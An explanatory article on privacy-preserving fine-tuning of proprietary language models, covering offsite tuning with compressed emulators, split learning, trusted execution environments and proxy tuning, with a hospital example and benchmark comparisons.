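# Offsite tuning and other ways to fine-tune a model without disclosing its full weights

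## What does it mean to fine-tune a model without receiving its weights?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples so that it gets better at one kind of work. The usual method needs the model and the examples on the same machines, which is a problem when one organisation (the provider) owns the model and wants to keep it secret, while another (the user) owns the examples and may not hand them over. Researchers have designed several ways for the two to train a model together anyway, and AI companies sell a simpler service in which the user has to trust the provider.

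Suppose a hospital has 2,000 discharge letters, each with a short summary by a doctor, and wants a proprietary language model to draft summaries in the same way. Its rules forbid sending the letters outside the hospital. Lausanne University Hospital is in a similar position. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) could not use cloud services or outside companies' models on patient data there, so in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* they tested six openly available models small enough to run on the hospital's own server. Several of the models could find a planted fact in a long letter almost without error, but their summaries of discharge letters were poor. At spotting names, dates and other identifying details, the best of the six scored about 0.34 out of 1, while a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, scored 0.94. This is one comparison on one task, but it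 suggests why a hospital might want to fine-tune a model.

### Weights, activations and gradients

A language model is a neural network, which processes data through a long chain of layers. Each layer contains many connections, and the strength of each connection is called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as repeatedly adjusting these weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The weights are what the model has learned. Anyone with all the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and change it freely.

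In simplified form, a layer takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, and passes the result h = Wx to the next layer. The numbers that pass between layers are called activations. When the hospital feeds in a discharge letter, software turns the text into numbers, the first layer turns those into activations, and each later layer works on the activations from the layer before it. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next word of the summary.

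During training, the software compares the model's prediction with the word the doctor actually wrote and computes an error. It then works backwards from the last layer to the first and calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to make the error smaller. The gradient for an early layer depends on the weights of all the layers after it, so adjusting the first layer correctly requires running the whole model, forwards and backwards, on the hospital's letters.

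*Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) illustrates the same point in its statement of the problem. If Θ is the model's weights and D is the user's data, ordinary fine-tuning looks for the change Δ that minimizes the error L(Θ + Δ, D). Every training step evaluates this expression, which contains both the provider's secret, Θ, and the user's secret, D.

The two secrets differ enormously in size and cost. A developer pre-trains a model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning datasets typically hold a few hundred to several thousand examples (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*). They are also more sensitive than pre-training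 data, since they often come from medical records or legal files.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each adapted model is as large as the original. Most of that turns out to be unnecessary. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. For a frozen weight matrix W₀, the layer computes

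h = W₀x + BAx

where B and A are two thin matrices and only these two receive updates. B starts out at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins to move it.

The saving comes from the shape of B and A. In GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, a square weight matrix can have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, B is 12,288 by 4 and A is 4 by 12,288, so together they hold 98,304 numbers. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 this way, and the file that stores one customised version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

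Everything specific to the hospital's letters could therefore fit in a file the size of a few photographs. But the file is useless without the original model, whose weights, W₀, are still part of the formula. LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning but doesn't settle who holds the weights during the process.

### What the two sides want

The provider wants to keep its weights secret because they are very expensive to make and a competitor could use them immediately. It also wants to be able to refuse harmful jobs, which are fine-tuning runs meant to make a model help with serious harm or stop refusing requests for such help. A provider that controls the training or the finished model has at least a chance to notice such a job and stop it.

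The user has a longer list of requirements. The hospital wants its records to stay private, and it wants a summary tool that is clearly better than what it could build from a free model. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. A design that loses much quality may therefore give the user no reason to use it. The hospital must also be able to afford the hardware. The Lausanne server had 72 gigabytes of graphics memory, about a fifth of what is needed just to load GPT-3. *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction*, a project on radiology reports, chose models that it could train on a single consumer graphics card, but most British hospitals probably lack even that.

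Finally, there is control over what the model learns and how long it stays in service. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of minority languages. A central developer is unlikely to build a separate version of its model for each of several hundred languages, but groups of speakers with access to the weights can build their own.

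### Why the two obvious answers fail

The hospital could send its letters to the provider, which protects the weights completely but exposes the data. How serious that is depends partly on where the hospital is. In the United States, the federal health department, HHS, allows hospitals to process patient records in a cloud service if the cloud company signs a contract making it responsible for safeguarding them. The Lausanne team faced stricter limits. Even where the law permits the transfer, the hospital has to rely on the provider's promises about what happens to the letters afterward.

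Keeping the letters in-house does not make them perfectly safe either. Du and colleagues describe attacks that use only a finished model's answers to work out whether a particular record was in its training data, and others that reconstruct pieces of the data. Every arrangement that produces a useful adapted model carries some of this risk, because the model has learned from the records. The designs below change who sees the records during training.

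The provider could instead send the weights to the hospital. The data then never moves, and the hospital can do as it likes with the model, but the provider permanently gives up control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer cannot recall open weights after release, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use them where nobody is monitoring. Chan and colleagues add that fine-tuning a downloaded model bypasses any filters the provider has placed on its own fine-tuning service. A confidential transfer to one trusted hospital is less drastic than publication, but the provider then depends on the hospital's security to protect a secret worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and one leak has the same effect as a public release.

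Federated learning does not normally keep a provider's weights private. Several institutions each train the model on their own data and share only the resulting changes to it. This method was designed to protect the data, and as Xiao and colleagues observe, every participant normally receives a copy of the whole model.

### Hosted fine-tuning, the baseline

Providers have mostly adopted the first answer and offer it as a service. In hosted fine-tuning, the user uploads data, and the provider trains, keeps and serves the adapted model. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes the steps for Gemini models. The user picks a base model and uploads a file of examples, preferably at least 100 to 500, to Google's storage. The user can also adjust a few settings, such as the number of passes over the data and how many parameters the job trains. When training ends,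 the user gets an address for sending queries to the model rather than a file of the model. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for tuning jobs lists a setting that writes the results to the user's own storage, but only for open source models.

Sometimes a cloud company acts as an intermediary between the two parties. In *Amazon Bedrock Security and Privacy*, AWS promises to tune a private copy of the chosen model, not to share the customer's data with the model's maker, and not to use the data to improve the original model. This limits who might see the hospital's letters, but the hospital must still send them to Amazon and trust it with them.

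With hosted fine-tuning, the provider also decides how long the adapted model stays available. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models already fine-tuned will keep running only until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI gave three months' notice that it will retire GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. A hospital that had built its summary tool on GPT-4.1 would have to find a replacement by then or ask OpenAI's sales team about dedicated capacity.

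### Three designs that keep the secrets apart

Offsite tuning, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2023, moves the training to the user. The provider sends the hospital an adapter, which is the small part of the model that the hospital will train, and an emulator, which is a compressed and weaker copy of the rest. The hospital trains the adapter on its letters, using the emulator in place of the missing layers, and sends back only the adapter. The provider puts the adapter into the full model to form the plug-in model, which stays with the provider.

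Split fine-tuning uses the model's real layers instead of a stand-in. The hospital runs some of them on its own machines and the provider runs the rest. At each training step they exchange activations in one direction and gradients in the other, so the hospital shares numbers derived from its letters but not the letters themselves. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents the method chiefly as a way to help organisations that lack computing power, because the server can do most of the computation. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends it to several institutions at once, such as a group of hospitals that cannot pool their records.

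The remaining design trains the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a computer meant to prevent even the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. The provider and the hospital each check a signed hardware report (an attestation) of which software is running inside. The provider then sends in the encrypted weights, the hospital sends in the encrypted letters, and training proceeds as usual. In some variants, the TEE does less. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider trains on ordinary chips, and a TEE afterwards recomputes parts of the work to verify that the provider did what it had agreed to do.

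The table gives the typical placement for each design, with open release for comparison. A cloud company may take the place of the provider in the hosted case, and the machine that contains a TEE may belong to either party or to a third party.

| Design | Weights | Training data | Training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | With anyone who downloads them | With the user | On the user's machines | With the user |
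| Hosted fine-tuning | With the provider | Uploaded to the provider | On the provider's machines | With the provider; the user sends queries |
| Offsite tuning | Full set with the provider; adapter and emulator also with the user | With the user | On the user's machines | With the provider, once the adapter comes back |
| Split fine-tuning | Some layers with the user, the others with the provider | With the user; activations and gradients cross over | On both sides, at every step | Divided between the two; running it takes both |
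| TEE fine-tuning | Encrypted outside the TEE, readable inside | Encrypted outside the TEE, readable inside | Inside the TEE | Inside the TEE, or wherever the parties agree to release it |

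## How does offsite tuning with an emulator work?

In offsite tuning, the user trains the adapter with the emulator, but the adapter is then used in the full model, where the original layers take the emulator's place. The method works only if the emulator resembles those layers closely enough that the change makes little difference. Most of the follow-up research has been about building a better emulator.

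### Cutting the model and compressing the middle

Xiao and colleagues split a model into its first few layers (A₁), a long middle section (E) and its last few layers (A₂). For an input x, the full model computes A₂(E(A₁(x))). A₁ and A₂ form the adapter, and each has two layers in the language-model experiments.

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose early and late layers handle different levels of abstraction. A task may require changes to either, so the adapter has layers at both ends. With the same number of trainable layers, training both ends worked much better than training only the first or only the last layers. Making the adapter larger did little to close the remaining gap to full fine-tuning.

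The provider next compresses E into the emulator, E*. The main technique, layer-drop, simply leaves out some of the layers. If the middle section has m layers, numbered from 0, and the provider wants to keep k of them, it keeps the layers with the numbers

i_j = ⌊ j × (m − 1)/(k − 1) ⌋ for j = 0, 1, …, k − 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. This rule always keeps the first and last middle layers and spaces the others evenly between them. OPT-1.3B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 24 layers. Four of them form the adapter, so m = 20, and Xiao and colleagues kept k = 8. The step is 19/7, or about 2.7, and the emulator consists of layers 0, 2, 5, 8, 10, 13, 16 and 19.

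Now layer 5 receives the output of layer 2 when it used to receive that of layer 4. The provider can repair some of this mismatch with distillation, which means training the emulator to reproduce the output of the original middle section. The training minimizes

L_distill = (1/N) Σ ‖E*(xᵢ) − E(xᵢ)‖²

where xᵢ stands for the activations that A₁ passes on for the i-th of N samples of pre-training text. The provider does this with its own data, before the user is involved. How much distillation helps seems to vary. On GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, offsite tuning without it improved perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) only from 20.4 to 19.7, compared with 14.9 with it. On OPT-1.3B, most of the improvement came without distillation.

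The hospital from the previous section would train A₁ and A₂ on its discharge letters, with E* fixed between them. It would then return the trained versions, A₁′ and A₂′, and the provider would put them around E to get the plug-in model, A₂′(E(A₁′(x))). Each side needs to send weights only once. The hospital can also train LoRA matrices inside the adapter layers instead of the layers themselves. On OPT-1.3B, this cut the number of trained weights from 201 million to 590,000 and barely changed the result.

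The plug-in model stays with the provider, so the hospital still has to send out every new letter it wants summarized. Xiao and colleagues limit their method to privacy during training and point to separate techniques, such as computing on encrypted data, for privacy during use. A hospital whose rules forbid sending out any patient letter would also need one of these techniques.

### What counts as success

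Xiao and colleagues set three conditions:

- The plug-in model must do better on the user's task than the original model without fine-tuning. Otherwise the training was pointless.
- The plug-in model must do better than the emulator with the trained adapter. Otherwise the user can keep the emulator and has no need for the provider.
- The plug-in model must come close to a fully fine-tuned model, so that the user gives up little quality for privacy.

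These conditions conflict. A more faithful emulator gives better gradients, but it is also a better model, and the user gets to keep it. Xiao and colleagues also tried pruning, which removes individual small weights, and quantization, which stores each weight with less precision. With either method, the emulator performed about as well as the plug-in model. Layer-drop produced a clear gap between the two, at least for language. On image classification the gap was small even with layer-drop, perhaps because a smaller model already handles those tasks well.

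The gap measures how much worse the emulator is as a product. Much of this literature treats it as a measure of "model privacy", which is a little misleading because the gap doesn't directly measure how much of the original model someone could reconstruct from the emulator.

### When a rough gradient is good enough

A model with two numbers shows how training against an emulator can succeed or fail. Its output is a × e, where the user trains a and the provider keeps e, which equals 1. The correct output is 1, and a starts at 0.5, so the error is 0.5. Full fine-tuning would raise a to 1 and remove the error.

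Suppose the provider sends an emulator with e* = 0.8. The user trains until 0.8 × a = 1, which gives a = 1.25. With this value of a, the full model outputs 1.25 × 1 = 1.25, so training has halved the error from 0.5 to 0.25. The table shows a as it rises, with gradients for the squared error. A negative gradient means that a should increase.

| Value of a | Gradient in the full model | Gradient in the emulator | Error of the full model with this a | Error of the emulator with this a |
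|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.96 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | −0.50 | −0.64 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −0.32 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1.25 | +0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

At the start the two gradients are almost equal, and following either one improves the full model. Beyond a = 1 they point in opposite directions, and further training on the emulator makes the full model worse. The user can't notice this, because the emulator's own error keeps falling to zero. The same problem affects any choice the user bases on the emulator's performance. Xiao and colleagues tried five learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and reported the runs with the best emulator performance, since a real user would return the adapters from those runs.

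The example also violates the requirement that the plug-in model outperform the emulator, since the emulator ends with no error and the plug-in model ends with an error of 0.25. If the emulator is cruder, with e* below two thirds, the plug-in model ends up further from the target than it was before training.

In the example, adjusting a can make up completely for any change to e, but a real emulator with half the layers usually lacks abilities that no adjustment of the adapter can restore, so the plug-in model tends to perform better than the emulator. The plug-in model can still do worse in practice. *CRaSh* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) applied plain layer-drop to OPT-1.3B with the trainable layers spread through the model. The emulator answered 23.7% of the questions in a factual test correctly, and the plug-in model only 16.4%.

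Rough gradients often work partly because each transformer layer adds a correction to its input and passes on the sum, so skipping a layer usually changes the activations only a little. Zhang and colleagues compared the activations of neighbouring layers and found them very similar from about the fifth layer onward. They also compared the weights reached by offsite tuning and full fine-tuning. Both solutions lay in the same "basin", a region of low error where the straight line between them crosses no ridge of higher error. In the two-number example, a = 1.25 and a = 1 also lie in the same basin. These findings fit the good results, but they come from fairly small models and don't guarantee that the method will work on a new task.

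### Choosing which layers to leave out

Uniform layer-drop treats all middle layers as equally dispensable, whereas CRaSh (clustering, removing and sharing) chooses which layers to remove based on how similar they are. The provider starts with each layer as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring clusters with the most similar outputs, until there are as many clusters as layers it wants to keep. It then keeps the layer at the centre of each cluster and removes the rest.

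In the sharing step, the remaining layers also stand in for the missing ones. If layers 8, 9 and 10 form a cluster, the emulator can run layer 9 three times. This restores the emulator's depth without adding weights. CRaSh also spreads the four trainable layers evenly through the model, whereas Xiao and colleagues put them at the two ends. The similarity measurements require some text, but the provider can use public datasets for similar tasks instead of the user's data.

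Most of CRaSh's gain over even spacing seems to come from sharing. CRaSh had higher plug-in scores than even spacing on nearly all of the eight tests with OPT-1.3B, but choosing layers by cluster without sharing scored lower than even spacing on five of them. Zhang and colleagues expect larger models to benefit more, because the clusters become more distinct as models grow. However, they ran their main experiments on models with fewer than 10 billion weights and sometimes found the similarity measure unstable.

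Similar outputs are only indirect evidence that a layer is dispensable. *ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) measures importance by removing layers and observing the effect. It gives every layer an importance score and a harmonizer, a very small network that can replace the layer. It then alternates between two kinds of training, both on general text unrelated to the user's task.

In one, the method randomly selects half of the layers, favouring low-scoring ones, replaces them with their harmonizers, and trains those harmonizers to predict the next word. It makes the replacements within four groups of neighbouring layers because removing too many layers in a row can make training collapse.

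The other updates the scores by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. The method draws three such half-replaced models and measures the error L_j of each on held-out text. Model j receives the reward

r_j = e^(−L_j) − the average of e^(−L) over the three models

which is positive if it did better than average. The scores of the layers that this model kept then rise, or fall if the reward is negative. After many rounds, a high score means that models with that layer tend to work better than models without it.

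The provider can now build emulators of different sizes from the same scores. The most important layers become the adapter, harmonizers replace the least important ones, and the others stay. The scores differed a good deal between OPT-6.7B and Llama 7B, but the first layer was important in both. This may help explain why including early layers in the original adapter was useful.

### Compressing inside the layers

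ScaleOT also weakens the layers it keeps. A transformer layer has an attention block, which relates the words in a text to each other, and a feed-forward block, which processes the activations for each word separately. Both consist mainly of weight matrices. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces, and keeping only the r largest pieces gives the closest possible matrix of rank r. LoRA's updates have the same kind of low-rank structure.

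Yao and colleagues found that reducing the rank of the feed-forward matrices damaged both the emulator and the plug-in model. When they reduced the rank of the attention matrices, the emulator's performance fell quickly while the plug-in model's fell slowly, so they compress only the attention matrices. On GPT-2 XL, this widened the plug-in model's average lead over the emulator from 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points but lowered the plug-in model's score by 0.8 points.

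ScaleOT arrived at this rule by experiment. Several of the same researchers then tried to derive the compression from an explicit goal. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, want to find the compression that minimizes

[L(plug-in) − L(full fine-tuning)] − λ [L(emulator) − L(plug-in)]

where L is the error on test data after training. The first bracket should be small, which means little lost quality. The second should be large, which means that the emulator is clearly worse than the plug-in model. The number λ sets how much weight the second aim gets. (The equation as printed in *GradOT* has the two terms of the second bracket the other way round, which would reward an emulator that beats the plug-in model. The score that follows from it has the correct sign.)

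The provider can't evaluate this goal directly, since it would need the user's data and a complete training run for every candidate emulator. GradOT approximates it by treating compression as a small change δ to the weights of a layer. Let g be the gradient for those weights and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. To a first approximation, compression changes the gradient by Hδ and the error by g·δ. The score for a candidate compression is therefore

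score(δ) = ‖Hδ‖₁ − λ g·δ

and the provider chooses the compression with the lowest score. A low score means that the gradients stay nearly the same while the model's error goes up. The two-number example started out this way. Replacing e = 1 with e* = 0.8 raised the initial squared error from 0.25 to 0.36 but only moved the gradient from −1 to −0.96.

For a layer with a million weights, H would have a trillion entries. GradOT replaces it with a combination of two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. The provider computes both matrices once for each model, using 1,500 examples from public tasks.

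The score then guides a different compression for each block:

- In the attention block, GradOT reduces the rank of each matrix. It always keeps the largest 5% of the rank-one pieces and selects the others by score, where ScaleOT selects by size alone.
- In the feed-forward block, it prunes channels. This block expands the activations into a much longer list of numbers, the channels, and then shrinks them again. Removing a channel deletes one column from the expanding matrix and the matching row from the shrinking one.

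Every layer remains in place, but with fewer weights. The emulators keep about 60% of the middle section's weights for OPT-1.3B and 70% for models with around 7 billion weights. The original method keeps considerably less, roughly one third of the middle layers.

The score does seem to matter. When the researchers compressed the attention blocks of OPT-1.3B without it, the plug-in model went from 3.8 points ahead on one science test to 0.2 points behind. But the derivation takes some shortcuts. The goal concerns the gradients that reach the adapter, while the score uses the gradients of each compressed layer separately, and only before fine-tuning begins. As the two-number example shows, gradients that match at the start can still point in opposite directions later.

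### Correcting the mismatch after training

Another option is to accept an imperfect emulator and correct the result. In the two-number example, a provider that knows both e and e* could multiply the returned 1.25 by 0.8 to get the correct value, 1. *EMLoC* (2025) describes a similar correction, which trains LoRA matrices on a lightweight emulator and adjusts them for the difference between emulator and original before moving them into the full model. Its purpose is to save memory for people who already have the full model, and it tailors the emulator to the downstream task. A provider that never sees the user's data would have to adapt this procedure.

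Most of the newest variants assume that several users want to improve one model together. The survey *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models* (2025) lists FedOT and FATE-LLM as systems that extend offsite tuning to this federated setting. In *FedProxy*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that the adapter in such systems is too small to learn enough, so they remove the separation between adapter and emulator. The provider removes the layers that least change the direction of the activations passing through them, and the users train everything that remains. The provider then combines the users' versions, giving less influence to updates that conflict with the majority.

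Each layer of this smaller model corresponds to a layer of the original, so after training, the provider replaces the original layers with the trained ones. Fan and colleagues report that in tests with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, this method clearly beats three versions of offsite tuning and approaches the quality of training on pooled data. The drawback is that at 50% compression, each user holds about half of the model's real layers.

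In *Federated Foundation Models Fine-Tuning with Heterogeneous Compressed Clients* (2026), groups of users receive copies of the model with different degrees of low-rank compression and train small matrices inside them. The provider merges the results into one weak but adapted model and uses it as a teacher for the full model, rather than transplanting the users' layers. The full model is meant to learn the task from this weaker teacher and still surpass it. This avoids putting trained layers next to layers they weren't trained with, but the provider has to run another round of training.

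### Adapting a model through its outputs

Two other designs need no emulator, because the user adapts what comes out of the model and leaves its layers alone.

In *PEMA* (Kim, Kim and Bak, 2023), the user sends the provider an input, such as an English sentence to translate. For each word the model generates, the provider returns the last layer's activations. The user pairs them with the word at that position in the user's own translation. These pairs are the "external memory" in the method's full name, plug-in external memory adaptation.

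From this memory the user trains a small low-rank network that turns the provider's activations into a prediction of the right word. Part of the training requires the network to be able to reconstruct the original activations, which helps it retain the large model's general knowledge. In use, the system mixes two probability distributions for the next word:

P = λ P_adapted + (1 − λ) P_original

The share λ starts high and shrinks over the sentence, so the small network sets the direction at the beginning and the large model, which is better at keeping a text coherent, takes over later.

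Before fine-tuning, a version of OPT-1.3B had a BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, of 9.6 on English-to-German translation. PEMA raised the score to 12.9 and full fine-tuning raised it to 10.2, but offsite tuning lowered it to 7.7. PEMA's gain was smaller with a 30-billion-weight model, from 18.2 to 19.2. PEMA also preserved meaning best when rewriting informal sentences as formal ones, although full fine-tuning made them more formal.

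However, PEMA would not suit the hospital, which would have to send its discharge letters to the provider to build the memory. Only the doctors' summaries would stay private. The user also needs a copy of the model's output head, the final matrix that turns activations into word scores. Kim and colleagues note that current proprietary providers don't share this, and suggest that users might train a replacement.

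Proxy tuning requires even less from the provider. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, have the user fine-tune a small open model and apply the resulting change in its predictions to the large one. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If s_large, s_tuned and s_untuned are the scores from the large model and from the small model after and before fine-tuning, the combined system uses

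softmax(s_large + s_tuned − s_untuned)

Suppose the large model gives "released" a score of 3 and "discharged" a score of 2, but the hospital's doctors always write "discharged". Fine-tuning raises the small model's score for "discharged" from 1 to 3 and lowers its score for "released" from 2 to 1.5. Adding these differences to the large model's scores gives 4 for "discharged" and 2.5 for "released". If these were the only two options, the probability of "discharged" would rise from 27% to 82%. The small models run at the hospital, so the training letters can stay there, but the provider still sees each new letter.

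Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 to steer the 70-billion-weight base model, which had no chat training. On average, this closed 88% of the gap to the large chat model. It closed only about half of the gap on arithmetic word problems, where accuracy rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with the large chat model's 51.8%. Instruction training mostly affects style and the way a model sets out its reasoning, which probably transfer from a small model more easily than mathematical skill does.

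The hospital's case is closer to their experiments with one specific task. After they trained the small model on trivia questions, the steered 70-billion-weight model answered 62.7% correctly, close to the 63.1% of a directly fine-tuned one. On arithmetic it reached 53.9%, against 67.9% for direct fine-tuning and 40.6% for the small tuned model. Programming went less well. On one of two tests, the steered large model scored 50.6% and the 7-billion-weight coding model that steered it scored 53.6%, so a user with that kind of task would be better off with the small model alone.

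Proxy tuning also depends on how much of the model's output the provider reveals. Liu and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5, whose interface returned scores for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written answer. This limited them to multiple-choice questions, which they chose to be about recent news. Accuracy rose only from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though they had trained the small model on articles retrieved for those questions.

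The basic method also requires both models to use the same set of tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by combining the models' predictions byte by byte. With this method, a tuned OLMo 2 model with one billion weights steered Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another developer. The combination consistently outperformed both the small tuned model and the large untuned one.

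## How much adaptation quality does offsite tuning lose?

On short question-answering tests with a small model, the best versions of offsite tuning lose almost nothing compared with full fine-tuning, but they lose much more on arithmetic and code. For larger models, the loss is usually unknown because most researchers haven't run full fine-tuning for comparison.

A plug-in model's score means little by itself, because the original model already answers many questions correctly without training. It is more informative to ask how much of the improvement from full fine-tuning survives:

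share of gain kept = (plug-in score − untuned score) / (full fine-tuning score − untuned score)

The best data on how much quality offsite tuning loses are for OPT-1.3B. In *GradOT*, Yao and colleagues list results for five versions of offsite tuning, averaged over eight tests. Seven are multiple choice, on subjects such as school science and everyday physical reasoning. The eighth, WebQuestions, requires the model to write short factual answers. The untuned model averages 42.5%, and full fine-tuning raises this by 7.4 points to 49.9%.

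| Version | Plug-in model | Share of gain kept | Tuned emulator alone | Plug-in model's lead over emulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-drop | 46.5% | 54% | 43.2% | 3.3 points |
| CRaSh | 48.4% | 80% | 43.6% | 4.8 points |
| Layer-drop with distillation | 49.0% | 88% | 46.6% | 2.4 points |
| GradOT | 49.8% | 99% | 45.0% | 4.8 points |
| ScaleOT | 49.9% | 100% | 46.2% | 3.7 points |

GradOT and ScaleOT are effectively tied. Based on the test sizes that Zhang and colleagues list in *CRaSh*, the eight-test average has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, or about 5 percentage points in the share column. The full fine-tuning baseline is also uncertain. Its scores in *ScaleOT* and *GradOT* match, to the decimal, the ones Xiao and colleagues published in 2023, so all five shares seem to depend on a single set of runs. If a more carefully tuned baseline had reached 51%, GradOT's share would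 be 86%.

### Weak tasks behind a good average

The average hides large differences between tests. Xiao and colleagues' results for OPT-1.3B with a distilled emulator, the version that keeps 88% overall, look like this:

| Test | Untuned | Full fine-tuning | Plug-in model | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 23.4% | 31.4% | 29.0% | 70% |
| PIQA | 71.6% | 75.2% | 74.5% | 81% |
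| ARC-Easy | 56.9% | 61.3% | 59.4% | 57% |
| ARC-Challenge | 23.5% | 27.7% | 27.8% | 102% |
| HellaSwag | 41.5% | 42.7% | 43.3% | 150% |
| SciQ | 84.4% | 92.5% | 92.9% | 105% |
| WebQuestions | 4.6% | 31.2% | 26.2% | 81% |
| RACE | 34.2% | 37.0% | 38.9% | 168% |

On WebQuestions, the plug-in model scores 5 points below full fine-tuning, the largest loss in the table. WebQuestions also accounts for 45% of the total gain from full fine-tuning, so it affects the average more than any other test. GPT-2 XL lost even more. Its plug-in model scored 19.9%, against 26.4% for full fine-tuning, and was only one point better than the emulator the user already had.

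RACE, a reading test, raises the average because the plug-in model beats full fine-tuning there. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large models have more weights than such tasks need, so training all of them may be unnecessary. ScaleOT reaches 100% partly because this gain offsets losses on other tests. Its plug-in model scores about 3 points below full fine-tuning on both OpenBookQA and WebQuestions, but 3.8 points above it on RACE. A user whose task resembles WebQuestions would still notice the loss.

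### Models with 7 and 13 billion weights

Xiao and colleagues lacked the computing power to fully fine-tune OPT-6.7B or the multilingual BLOOM-7.1B, so they compared the plug-in models only with untuned ones. Offsite tuning with plain layer-drop raised the average score on eight tests from 48.4% to 53.0% for OPT-6.7B and from 46.0% to 52.1% for BLOOM-7.1B. The later results for OPT-6.7B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B have no full fine-tuning baseline either. They show that offsite tuning helps models of this size, but nobody can use them to calculate what share of full fine-tuning's gain it keeps.

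| Version | OPT-6.7B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 48.4% | 49.8% |
| Layer-drop | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| CRaSh | 55.3% | 57.1% |
| GradOT | 55.4% | 58.2% |
| ScaleOT | 55.5% | 58.2% |
| ScaleOT without rank compression | 56.8% | 61.2% |

(The layer-drop average for LLaMA-7B is a correction. *ScaleOT* and *GradOT* both print 54.1%, which includes a SciQ score of 83.5%. The table in *CRaSh* has 93.5%, and the lower number would put the tuned model well below the untuned one, so it is probably a typing error. With the correction, GradOT's lead over layer-drop shrinks from 4.1 points to 2.9.)

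The last row allows a rough estimate of how much of full fine-tuning's gain each method keeps. If full fine-tuning of LLaMA-7B would reach at least the 61.2% that Yao and colleagues got from ScaleOT without its rank compression, then GradOT and standard ScaleOT keep at most 74% of the gain, CRaSh 64% and layer-drop 48%. The assumption could be wrong, since plug-in models sometimes beat full fine-tuning. Still, the estimate is a reason not to expect the near-perfect results from OPT-1.3B to hold for larger models.

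Zhang and colleagues varied the number of layers in their OPT-6.7B emulator and report that the plug-in model came close to full fine-tuning once the emulator had 50–60% of the original's layers. However, their results table has no full fine-tuning score for this model. Even an emulator with 6 layers, 4 of them trainable, improved the 32-layer model somewhat.

Yao and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B on only four tasks. GradOT raised its ARC-Challenge score from 43.9% to 50.1%, while layer-drop scored 43.8%. On WebQuestions, the untuned model scored 0.0% and the GradOT plug-in model scored 48.1%. A model this size probably scored zero because it didn't put its answers in the form the test accepts, so some of the gain likely came from learning the format. LLaMA-7B also started at zero on WebQuestions, which accounts for 57% of GradOT's total gain on that model.

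### Which design choices matter

Yao and colleagues found that ScaleOT improved as they increased the number of trainable layers to four, but training eight worked no better. As the previous section described, training layers at both ends of the model beats training the same number at one end. The exact position of the layers otherwise seems less important. When Zhang and colleagues spread the four trainable layers evenly through OPT-1.3B, plain layer-drop's average score barely changed, although its WebQuestions score fell by 5 points.

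Without distillation, layer-drop keeps 54% of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning on OPT-1.3B; with distillation, it keeps 88%. CRaSh gets much of the same benefit without distillation, using layer sharing to raise average accuracy from 46.2% to 48.4%.

LoRA barely changed perplexity in Xiao and colleagues' tests, but accuracy dropped with LoRA on almost all of the question-answering tests that Zhang and colleagues ran. Perplexity on ordinary text may not be sensitive enough to show the loss.

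A provider also has to build the emulator without seeing the user's data. For CRaSh, this makes little difference if the provider can guess the type of task. The plug-in model averaged 34.7% over four tests when layers were chosen using public datasets for similar tasks, 34.6% using the user's own task, and 33.1% using general Wikipedia text.

*EMLoC* suggests the opposite for more specialised tasks. It tested low-rank emulators of InternVL2.5-8B, a model that answers questions about images. On WebSRC, a test about web pages, the full model scored 79.6% after training on an emulator fitted to 64 examples of the task. It scored 74.6% with an emulator built from general image captions, even though that emulator had extra pre-training. On medical images the difference was only 0.3 points.

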